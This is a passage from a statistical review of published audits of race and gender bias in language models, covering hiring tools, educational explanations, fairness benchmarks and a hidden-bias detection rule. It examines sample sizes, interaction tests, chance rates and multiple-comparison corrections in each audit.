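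The researchers' own summary, VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), attributes the pattern to stereotypes about Black men. The model would produce the same contrast if it instead gave Black women an extra bonus, so the contrast does not support one explanation over the other.

A standard error of 0.04 also implies that scores have a standard deviation of roughly 12 points even after the regression accounts for the résumé, which is about 40 times the penalty for Black men. With 4,000 résumés instead of 361,000, the same penalty would be significant in only about 9% of audits, and most researchers would report no bias against Black men. The null result in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, for example, could not rule out an effect this small.

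A small average gap in scores can still affect who passes a cut-off. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so a gap of 0.3 points could arise if 6% of Black men's résumés dropped by one step. About 35% of résumés reached a cut-off of 80. Compared with white men, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass, white women were 1.4 points more likely, and Black women were 1.7 points more likely. The interaction in the pass rate is therefore 1.7 points.

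An and colleagues checked their results by repeating the analysis on 500 random subsamples, each with a fifth of the résumés. Black women's advantage over white men exceeded 0.20 points in more than 99% of the subsamples, which shows that no small set of résumés produced the result. But the subsamples all use the same list of names, so they cannot show whether another list would give the same result.

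### The Bloomberg test and its rebuttal

Bloomberg reporters asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rank eight nearly identical résumés for each of four jobs, and repeated the ranking 1,000 times per job. Each résumé carried a name from one of eight groups, which crossed four races with two genders. The reporters used 100 names per group, while *The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used four per group to audit GPT-3.5.

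Without bias, each of the eight groups should come first in 12.5% of rankings. FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024) recounts reporters' finding that GPT-3.5 favoured some groups enough to fail the benchmarks used to assess job discrimination. If the benchmark is the four-fifths rule, a fair model would often fail it too. Over 1,000 random rankings, the group that comes first most often typically does so about 141 times and the group that comes first least often about 109 times, a ratio of 0.77, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

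Lerner made a similar objection in *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis* and ran chi-square tests on the published counts. For GPT-3.5, the groups differed significantly for financial analysts and HR specialists, but not for software engineers (p = 0.47) or retail managers. For GPT-4, the groups did not differ significantly for any of the four jobs.

Lerner writes in the headline that ChatGPT "isn't racist", which is a stronger claim than these tests support. Two of the eight tests were highly significant, and the other six do not prove that there was no bias. Lerner concedes in a footnote that 10,000 rankings might have revealed more.

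The software engineering figures also conflict. Bloomberg reported that Black women's names came first 11% of the time, 36% less often than the most successful group, which must therefore have come first about 17% of the time. With 1,000 rankings, a gap that large gives a p-value of about 0.004, not the 0.47 from Lerner's test. Either Bloomberg and Lerner used different data, or one of them made an error.

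Neither analysis tested for an interaction. With 1,000 rankings, the interaction between race and gender in the share of first places, estimated from Black and White men and women, would have a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. It would have to be at least about 6 points to be detected with 80% power, which is half of the 12.5% share that each group would get by chance.

### Three answers about GPT-3.5

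In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. They made eight versions of each of 801 applications, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by replacing names, pronouns and other clues. Each race and gender had 20 full names. The models rated every version from 1 to 5.

GPT-3.5 rated women above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above White ones. That contradicts two other audits of the same model family:

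| Audit | Task | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | Women ahead by 0.45 points | White applicants ahead by 0.07 points |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rating from 1 to 5 | Women ahead | Black applicants ahead |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to a callback | Men ahead by 1.9 percentage points | White applicants ahead by 2.1 percentage points |

Small samples of replies cannot explain why the audits disagree about which gender has an advantage. An and colleagues found an advantage for women with a p-value below 0.001, while Gao and colleagues found an advantage for men with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 2.1 points.

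The audits may disagree because their tasks differ. GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of the applicants in Gao and colleagues' audit, so the gap between groups depends on how the model treats the weakest applications. With a cut-off of 80, the gap in An and colleagues' audit depends on the strongest third. Gaebler and colleagues found that moving the cut-off can change the direction of a gap. In their comparison of the real applicants' original ratings, Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than White applicants to get a 5, but less likely to get at least a 4. The estimates of these differences were imprecise, and the differences could also reflect qualifications.

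Prompt wording and location seem less important, at least for the teaching jobs. Four rewordings changed the gaps in GPT-3.5's ratings only slightly. The pattern also held when a mostly White district in West Virginia replaced the racially diverse one in Texas.

The choice of names may matter more. In Gao and colleagues' audit, changing the applicant's name changed the decision of one newer model, GPT-oss-120b, in 2,803 of 24,024 pairs. The model favored the White applicant in 1,382 of these pairs and the Black applicant in 1,421. If these changes are not random variation between runs, individual names affect this model far more than race does. Gao and colleagues clustered their standard errors by job posting, which does not account for the choice of names.

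In the supplemental material to the later version of their paper, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues added a random effect for each name across 11 models, and the race and gender gaps barely changed. A few odd names are therefore unlikely to explain their result, but a feature shared by a whole list of names, such as how common they are, could still explain it.

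Audits may also disagree because they tested different versions of a model. "GPT-3.5" covers several releases, and Gaebler and colleagues used one from January 2024, while Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023. But version alone may not explain the disagreement. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier hiring audits of a single release, one of which found extensive race and gender bias and the other none. The audit that found none may have had too little statistical power to detect bias, which weakens this comparison.

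To settle whether the names or the tasks cause the disagreement, an auditor could run one release of a model on every combination of the three tasks and the three lists of names. The cause is whichever of the two changes the direction of the gap.

Gaebler and colleagues' regression included race and gender only as separate terms, so it could not detect a penalty specific to Black men like the one An and colleagues found. Gaebler and colleagues' data could reveal an interaction between gender and being Black rather than White only if it were at least about 0.1 points, given 801 applications and their estimate that repeated ratings of one applicant vary by about 0.5 points. The threshold would be higher if the interaction varied between applications or names.

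### Have newer models reversed the bias?

The results for newer models conflict less. Gao and colleagues tested 13 models released between March 2024 and April 2026. Seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points, and these gaps remained significant after correction for the number of models. Two others favoured them by about 0.4 points, but these gaps were not significant after correction, and four models showed no significant gap. Of the 12 newer models tested for gender bias, ten favoured women before correction and none favoured men. The biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found in their automated search also favoured women and minorities.

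Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of hiring bias reversed between generations of models. Their evidence for the newer models is good, but GPT-3.5 is the only older model they tested. For a claim about generations, each model counts as one observation, no matter how many résumés it is tested on. Other audits of older models conflict with this conclusion. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-white people, and Gaebler and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude 2 and Claude Instant.

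OpenAI's models have moved toward neutrality. Their gap went from 2.1 points in favour of White names to 0.6 in favour of Black names and then to almost zero. But GLM-5.1, the most recent model in the audit, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names, which does not fit the audit's suggestion that the newest models are moving toward neutrality.

The evidence for a third claim, that models which favour Black names also tend to favour women's names, comes from one model, GPT-3.5. The correlation between the race and gender gaps is 0.31 across the 13 models with both results, but −0.07 without GPT-3.5.

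The overall approval rates are another reason for caution. GPT-oss-120b approved 13% of applicants in the race comparison and 45% in the gender comparison, although both used the same kind of profile and the same prompt. Gao and colleagues do not explain this difference, which is far larger than any race or gender gap they report.

### Sorting the disagreements

The dispute between Bloomberg and Lerner is mostly statistical, because Lerner tested Bloomberg's published counts, although their figures for software engineers conflict. The contrast between a bias "85% of the time" and gaps of one or two percentage points is also mostly statistical, since the first figure is a share of tests and the second is the size of a difference. An audit that finds no penalty for Black men may also be compatible with An and colleagues' result if the audit's sample was too small to detect one.

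The reversal in Wilson and Caliskan's audit comes from the names, because the models, résumés and tests stayed the same. The conflict over GPT-3.5 must come at least partly from names, tasks or versions, and the published results cannot separate these. For the newer models, differences between the models themselves are a better explanation, because Gao and colleagues gave all of them the same task. The table compares what each conclusion rests on:

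| Audit | Main independent units | Cells | Test | Correction for number of tests | Interaction of race and gender | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 20 names per cell, 554 résumés, 3 related models | 4 | Chi-square for each model and occupation | None reported | Claimed but not tested | White and male names favoured, with the race result reversed for equally common names |
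| An and colleagues | About 361,000 résumés for 20 jobs | 4 | Regression | None reported | Not reported, but works out at +0.459 points | Women favoured, Black men penalised |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 801 applications, 20 names per cell | 8 | Regression, with errors grouped by application | None reported | Not estimated | Women and minorities moderately favoured |
| Bloomberg | 1,000 rankings per job and model, 100 names per cell | 8 | Discrimination benchmark, then Lerner's chi-square | None reported | Not estimated | Bias varies by job, and is significant for two of four jobs with GPT-3.5 |
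| Gao and colleagues | About 6,000 job postings, 14 models | 4 | McNemar's test, with errors grouped by posting | Bonferroni across models | Not reported, and readers cannot calculate it | GPT-3.5 favours White and male names, while newer models favour Black and female names or neither |

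## Tests used in audits of education, medicine and benchmark answers

Outside hiring, auditors have measured how difficult a model's explanations are, whether its answers are right, and whether changing a word changes the answer. Several conclude that biases compound or stay hidden until two attributes are combined. Most of these conclusions are based on gaps between groups, and a few are based on samples so small that chance could explain the results.

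### One hundred students per country

Gupta and colleagues asked four models to explain mathematics and science problems to students described in the prompt. Each Indian student had eight attributes, including caste, income, disability, college tier and language of schooling, and each American student had seven. The researchers used 100 of the 5,184 possible Indian combinations and 100 of the 4,860 American ones. They scored each explanation by its US school grade level, averaged across three readability formulas.

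An education audit compared groups with t-tests and controlled the false discovery rate. All four models gave high-income students more complex explanations than low-income students, with a Cohen's d between 0.21 and 0.81. College tier and disability also affected complexity, although GPT-OSS-20B gave disabled students more complex explanations than non-disabled students.

The p-values are probably too small, because the tests seem to count explanations instead of student profiles. On Indian entrance-exam questions, GPT-4o-mini's gap between students at the elite IITs and at state colleges had an effect size (d) of 0.17 and a p-value below 0.001. With groups of 26 and 24 profiles, a d of 0.17 is only 0.6 standard errors from zero. It becomes significant only if each of the 50 explanations per profile counts as a separate observation.

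### Why opposite corners hide an interaction

The claim of compounding rests largely on comparisons between the most privileged and the most marginalised students. In one comparison, high-income IIT students are 1.15 grade levels above low-income students at state colleges, a difference that Gupta and colleagues call an interaction of college tier and income.

In a balanced two-by-two table, that gap cannot reveal an interaction. In the applicant example, the average gender and minority gaps of 3.5 and 5.5 points add up to 9, exactly the gap between the majority man and the minority woman. The two totals always match:

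½[(m₀₀ − m₁₀) + (m₀₁ − m₁₁)] + ½[(m₀₀ − m₀₁) + (m₁₀ − m₁₁)] = m₀₀ − m₁₁

The sum of the average gaps equals the gap between the opposite corners m₀₀ and m₁₁, whatever the interaction, because m₁₀ and m₀₁ cancel. With more two-valued attributes, pairwise interactions still cancel, and only interactions among an odd number of attributes (three, five and so on) can make the sum and the gap differ.

The 1.15-level gap exceeds the sum of the average gaps, about 0.8 levels (0.43 for income and roughly 0.35 for college tier). But the table is larger than two by two because it also includes middle-income students and two other college tiers, and each corner probably has only about ten profiles. If 3 of 10 profiles in the first corner and 6 of 9 in the second were disabled, the disability penalty alone would widen the gap by about 0.2 levels.

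The reported disability penalty by caste is closer to a real test. Disabled students from Scheduled Tribes (ST) got explanations 1.06 levels simpler than other ST students did, while the penalty for Scheduled Castes (SC) was 0.54 levels. The difference of 0.52 is an interaction contrast. If the figures come from the 100 profiles, half of each caste's profiles describe disabled students, and the standard deviation between profiles due to other attributes is 0.33 levels, then the standard error is about 0.27 and this contrast, the largest of six, is not significant even before correction for multiple comparisons.

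Another candidate is the language of schooling. At the IITs, students from Hindi or regional-language schools reportedly got explanations about 2.6 levels simpler than those given to students from English-language schools. But no model's published average gap for language exceeds 0.4 levels. If the 2.6 levels were an average for one of four equally common tiers, the other three tiers would have to favour Hindi and regional-language students by about a third of a level on average. The larger figure more likely compares a few extreme profiles, which can be misleading. For example, GPT-4o's highest-scoring explanations all went to English-language students, but its average on one of the two problem sets slightly favoured the others.

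Gupta and colleagues also found that the variance of grade levels rose from 3.77 to 5.31 as they added attributes to the prompt. Purely additive effects would raise the variance too, but an income gap of 0.43 levels would add only about 0.03. Most of the rise must have another cause, possibly that longer descriptions produce more varied explanations.

Caste itself had no significant effect in most comparisons. The paper suggests that caste acts indirectly through income and college tier. That could happen among real students, but here the prompt states all three attributes and the sampling roughly balances them, so any remaining correlation among them comes from which 100 profiles the researchers drew.

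The eight Indian attributes have 110 independent pairwise contrasts, so 100 profiles are too few to estimate them all, even with more explanations per profile. Collecting one explanation for each of the 5,184 combinations would require about as many explanations as the 5,000 the researchers collected per model for the exam questions. If scores have a standard deviation of about 2.2 levels and the problems are assigned at random, that design would have 80% power to detect an interaction of 0.34 levels between two attributes with two values each, before correction for other tests.

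### Adding an attribute to a benchmark question

Zhang and colleagues built the ComFair benchmark by adding attributes to existing fairness questions, for example changing "the female employee" to "the older female employee". They made 479,066 versions from 22,763 originals, about 21 for each, and ran ten models once on every item at a temperature of zero.

For questions with a right answer, they report the share of originally correct answers that become wrong (introduced errors) and the share of originally wrong answers that become right (masked errors). These rates have different denominators, so chance alone can make them very different. Suppose a model's usual answer is correct on 98% of questions, and the model departs from its usual answer 1% of the time. Two runs on identical questions would then give about 1% introduced errors and 33% masked errors, although equal numbers of answers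 changed in each direction.

Some of the published rates depend on very few answers. When the researchers added "White" to gender questions in which the model had to choose an answer, GPT-5-mini had a masking rate of 100%. The percentages fit a set of about 250 questions in which all three original errors disappeared and five new ones appeared. An exact McNemar test comparing the five new errors with the three that disappeared gives a p-value of 0.73.

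Larger shifts appear when models have to recognise whether a statement is biased. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the percentages fit these counts:

| Word added to gender statements | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58 | 31 | 0.004 |
| Black | 44 | 93 | 0.00003 |

Zhang and colleagues did not run significance tests. With ten models and four added words, a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.00125, so only the shift for "Black" would pass. Even that test assumes the statements are independent.

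A model can also avoid both kinds of error by giving the same answer every time. Qwen3-8B changed none of its answers on gender statements and had the highest original F1 score, 0.891. A model that called every statement biased would get that score if about 80% of the statements were biased.

To check whether any extra word would have the same effect, the researchers inserted "standing" as a placebo. Across five models, "Black" raised the F1 score by 0.102 on average, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008. This control is useful, but it can't have used the same set of questions as the main results for that task. GPT-5-mini's original score in the main results was already 0.988 out of a maximum of 1, so it could not have risen by the 0.201 reported in the placebo check. The effect was also absent in both Qwen models, and five models are too few to generalise from (p = 0.09).

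For free text, GPT-5.2 both inserted the attributes and scored the replies for bias. When the researchers added "White" to gender prompts that models had to continue, bias scores rose in all ten models, by 6.6 points on average. A second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with GPT-5.2 on the direction of change in 32 of 40 comparisons across four added words. But a judge that always reported an increase would have agreed just as often, because GPT-5.2 found an increase in 32 of the 40.

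The benchmark compares an item that has one attribute with the same item after a second is added, so none of these results shows an interaction. Testing for an interaction would also require versions with "the employee" and "the older employee". Without them, we can't tell whether adding "older" has the same effect for every employee. Zhang and colleagues describe their benchmark as a test of sensitivity, and the data support that description.

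### Questions whose right answer is "unknown"

*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models on questions about two people, such as whether a Black man or a White woman was trying to buy drugs. Each question has an ambiguous version, where the text does not reveal which person it was and the right answer is "unknown", and a version where the text identifies the person.

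On ambiguous questions about race and gender, five of the six models answered "unknown", as they should, at least 99% of the time. This leaves at most a few dozen answers in which bias could appear, which makes the ratio-based largest-gap metric from Foulds and colleagues unreliable. The metric is zero if no group gets the outcome and infinite if one group gets it once and another never does. Accuracy rounded to 100% for both Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, yet the metric was zero for Claude and infinite for GPT-4o.

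The other group metric, subgroup fairness, stayed between 0.00 and 0.03, which Boufaied and colleagues describe as near zero. Because this metric weights gaps by group size, a score of 0.03 for a group with 5% of the data would mean a gap of 60 percentage points.

The most surprising finding is that, on race and gender questions where the text identifies the person, five models were more accurate when the right answer contradicted a stereotype. But for all six models, the published accuracy on these counter-stereotype questions equals the published stereotype score to two decimals. GPT-4o's stereotype score of 0.98 means that 99% of its definite answers followed the stereotype, yet its reported accuracy on counter-stereotype questions is 98%. Both can be true only if almost none of the questions contradict a stereotype, so either the comparison rests on very few questions or the table contains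 an error.

Boufaied and colleagues also ran 448 questions 20 times each at a temperature of 1. They flagged a question if at least one of the 20 replies was a stereotyped error. This rule flags more questions as the number of runs grows. A model with a 1% chance of such an error per run would have 18% of its questions flagged after 20 runs. The rule also ignores errors in the opposite direction. It flagged all of Llama 3's sampled ambiguous questions, although the model's directional bias score on the full set was only 0.01. Llama 3 often guessed, but its guesses did not favour either direction by much.

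The audit gives bootstrap intervals for accuracy but no significance tests between groups. It cannot estimate an interaction because the researchers kept only questions in which the two people differed in both attributes. That removed about two-thirds of the original questions, including those an additive baseline needs, which compared people of different races but the same gender, or of different genders but the same race.

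### How often chance triggers the hidden-bias rule

The HINTER tool from Souani and colleagues makes one call for each version of a text and reports a hidden bias when only the double change alters the answer. We can calculate how often random changes would satisfy this rule, assuming that

- identity has no effect, so all four versions have the same usual answer
- there are two possible answers
- each call independently departs from the usual answer with probability q, which is the same for every text.

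The rule applies when the first three answers agree and the fourth differs. Either the first three are the usual answer or all three depart from it, so the probability is

q(1 − q)³ + q³(1 − q)

For small q, this is close to q. The repeated runs from Boufaied and colleagues give realistic values, treating every reply other than a model's most common answer as a departure:

| Model | Departures from the most common answer | Texts with a "hidden bias" by chance |
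|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 26.6% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

These figures are rough because the questions had three options and the models ran at a temperature of 1. If the departures come mostly from a few unstable questions, the rule will apply less often.

About 2.0% of GPT-3.5's double changes to film reviews produced a hidden bias, which a q of 2.1% would be enough to explain. But chance alone would also make nearly half of all altered answers hidden, and the actual share was 28%. The share was almost the same for Llama 2, which ran with random sampling turned off. The hidden cases can therefore be explained without chance, though threshold effects remain possible.

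An auditor can measure the chance rate by sending the original text four times and applying the same rule. The auditor can also use the existing answers to compare how often each version is the odd one out. If only chance is at work, all four versions are equally likely to be the odd one out, so the version with both changes should be it no more often than any of the other three.

The overall figures from Souani and colleagues also depend on the task. Double changes altered GPT-3.5's answer for 7% of film reviews, which have two possible labels, and for 91% of European Union documents, where the model picks several labels from 100 and any difference counts. Across all models, single changes altered 9.3% of answers and double changes altered 14.6%. If two changes each had an independent 9.3% chance of altering the answer, at least one would do so in about 18% of cases, so the higher rate for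 double changes is not evidence that the changes amplify each other.

### The same rule for clinical decisions

The hidden-bias rule would flag a larger share of cases by chance in a medical audit. Young and Matthews cite an 8.7% disagreement rate for a clinical AI agent, which corresponds to a q of 4.6% when there are two possible actions. At that q, the rule would apply to about 4% of patients by chance, so an audit of 1,000 cases would report about 40 hidden biases even if the agent ignored identity.

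Young and Matthews can measure this noise from their repeated prompts, but having only two names per group limits them more. They must estimate an interaction between sex and being Black rather than white from eight names. A test on name averages has four degrees of freedom, so the estimate must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero to be significant. Adding cases or runs would not change that, but the version with explicit labels avoids the problem.

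### What each remedy would change

Of the three usual remedies, correcting for multiple comparisons would help these audits least, because Gupta and colleagues already applied a correction and two of the other audits ran no significance tests on their main comparisons. Repeated runs would help most where a result depends on a few changed answers. Only an additive baseline would turn any of the findings into evidence about an interaction, and each audit lacks different data needed to build one.

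| Audit | Correction for number of tests | Repeated runs | Additive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Already applied to group gaps, but the tests should use profile averages | Little change, as 100 profiles remain the limit | Needs more profiles, and could confirm or remove the claim of compounding |
| Zhang and colleagues | Would keep Claude 3.5's shift for "Black" but not for "White" | Would separate introduced and masked errors from random changes | Needs items with no attribute and with only the added one |
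| Boufaied and colleagues | Nothing to correct until they test differences between groups | Already done for 448 questions, but should count errors in both directions | Needs the discarded questions about people who differ in one attribute |
| Souani and colleagues | Would matter only after a test for each pair of words | Would remove chance cases for chatbots, but not for deterministic classifiers | Needs probabilities or averaged answers for the four existing versions |
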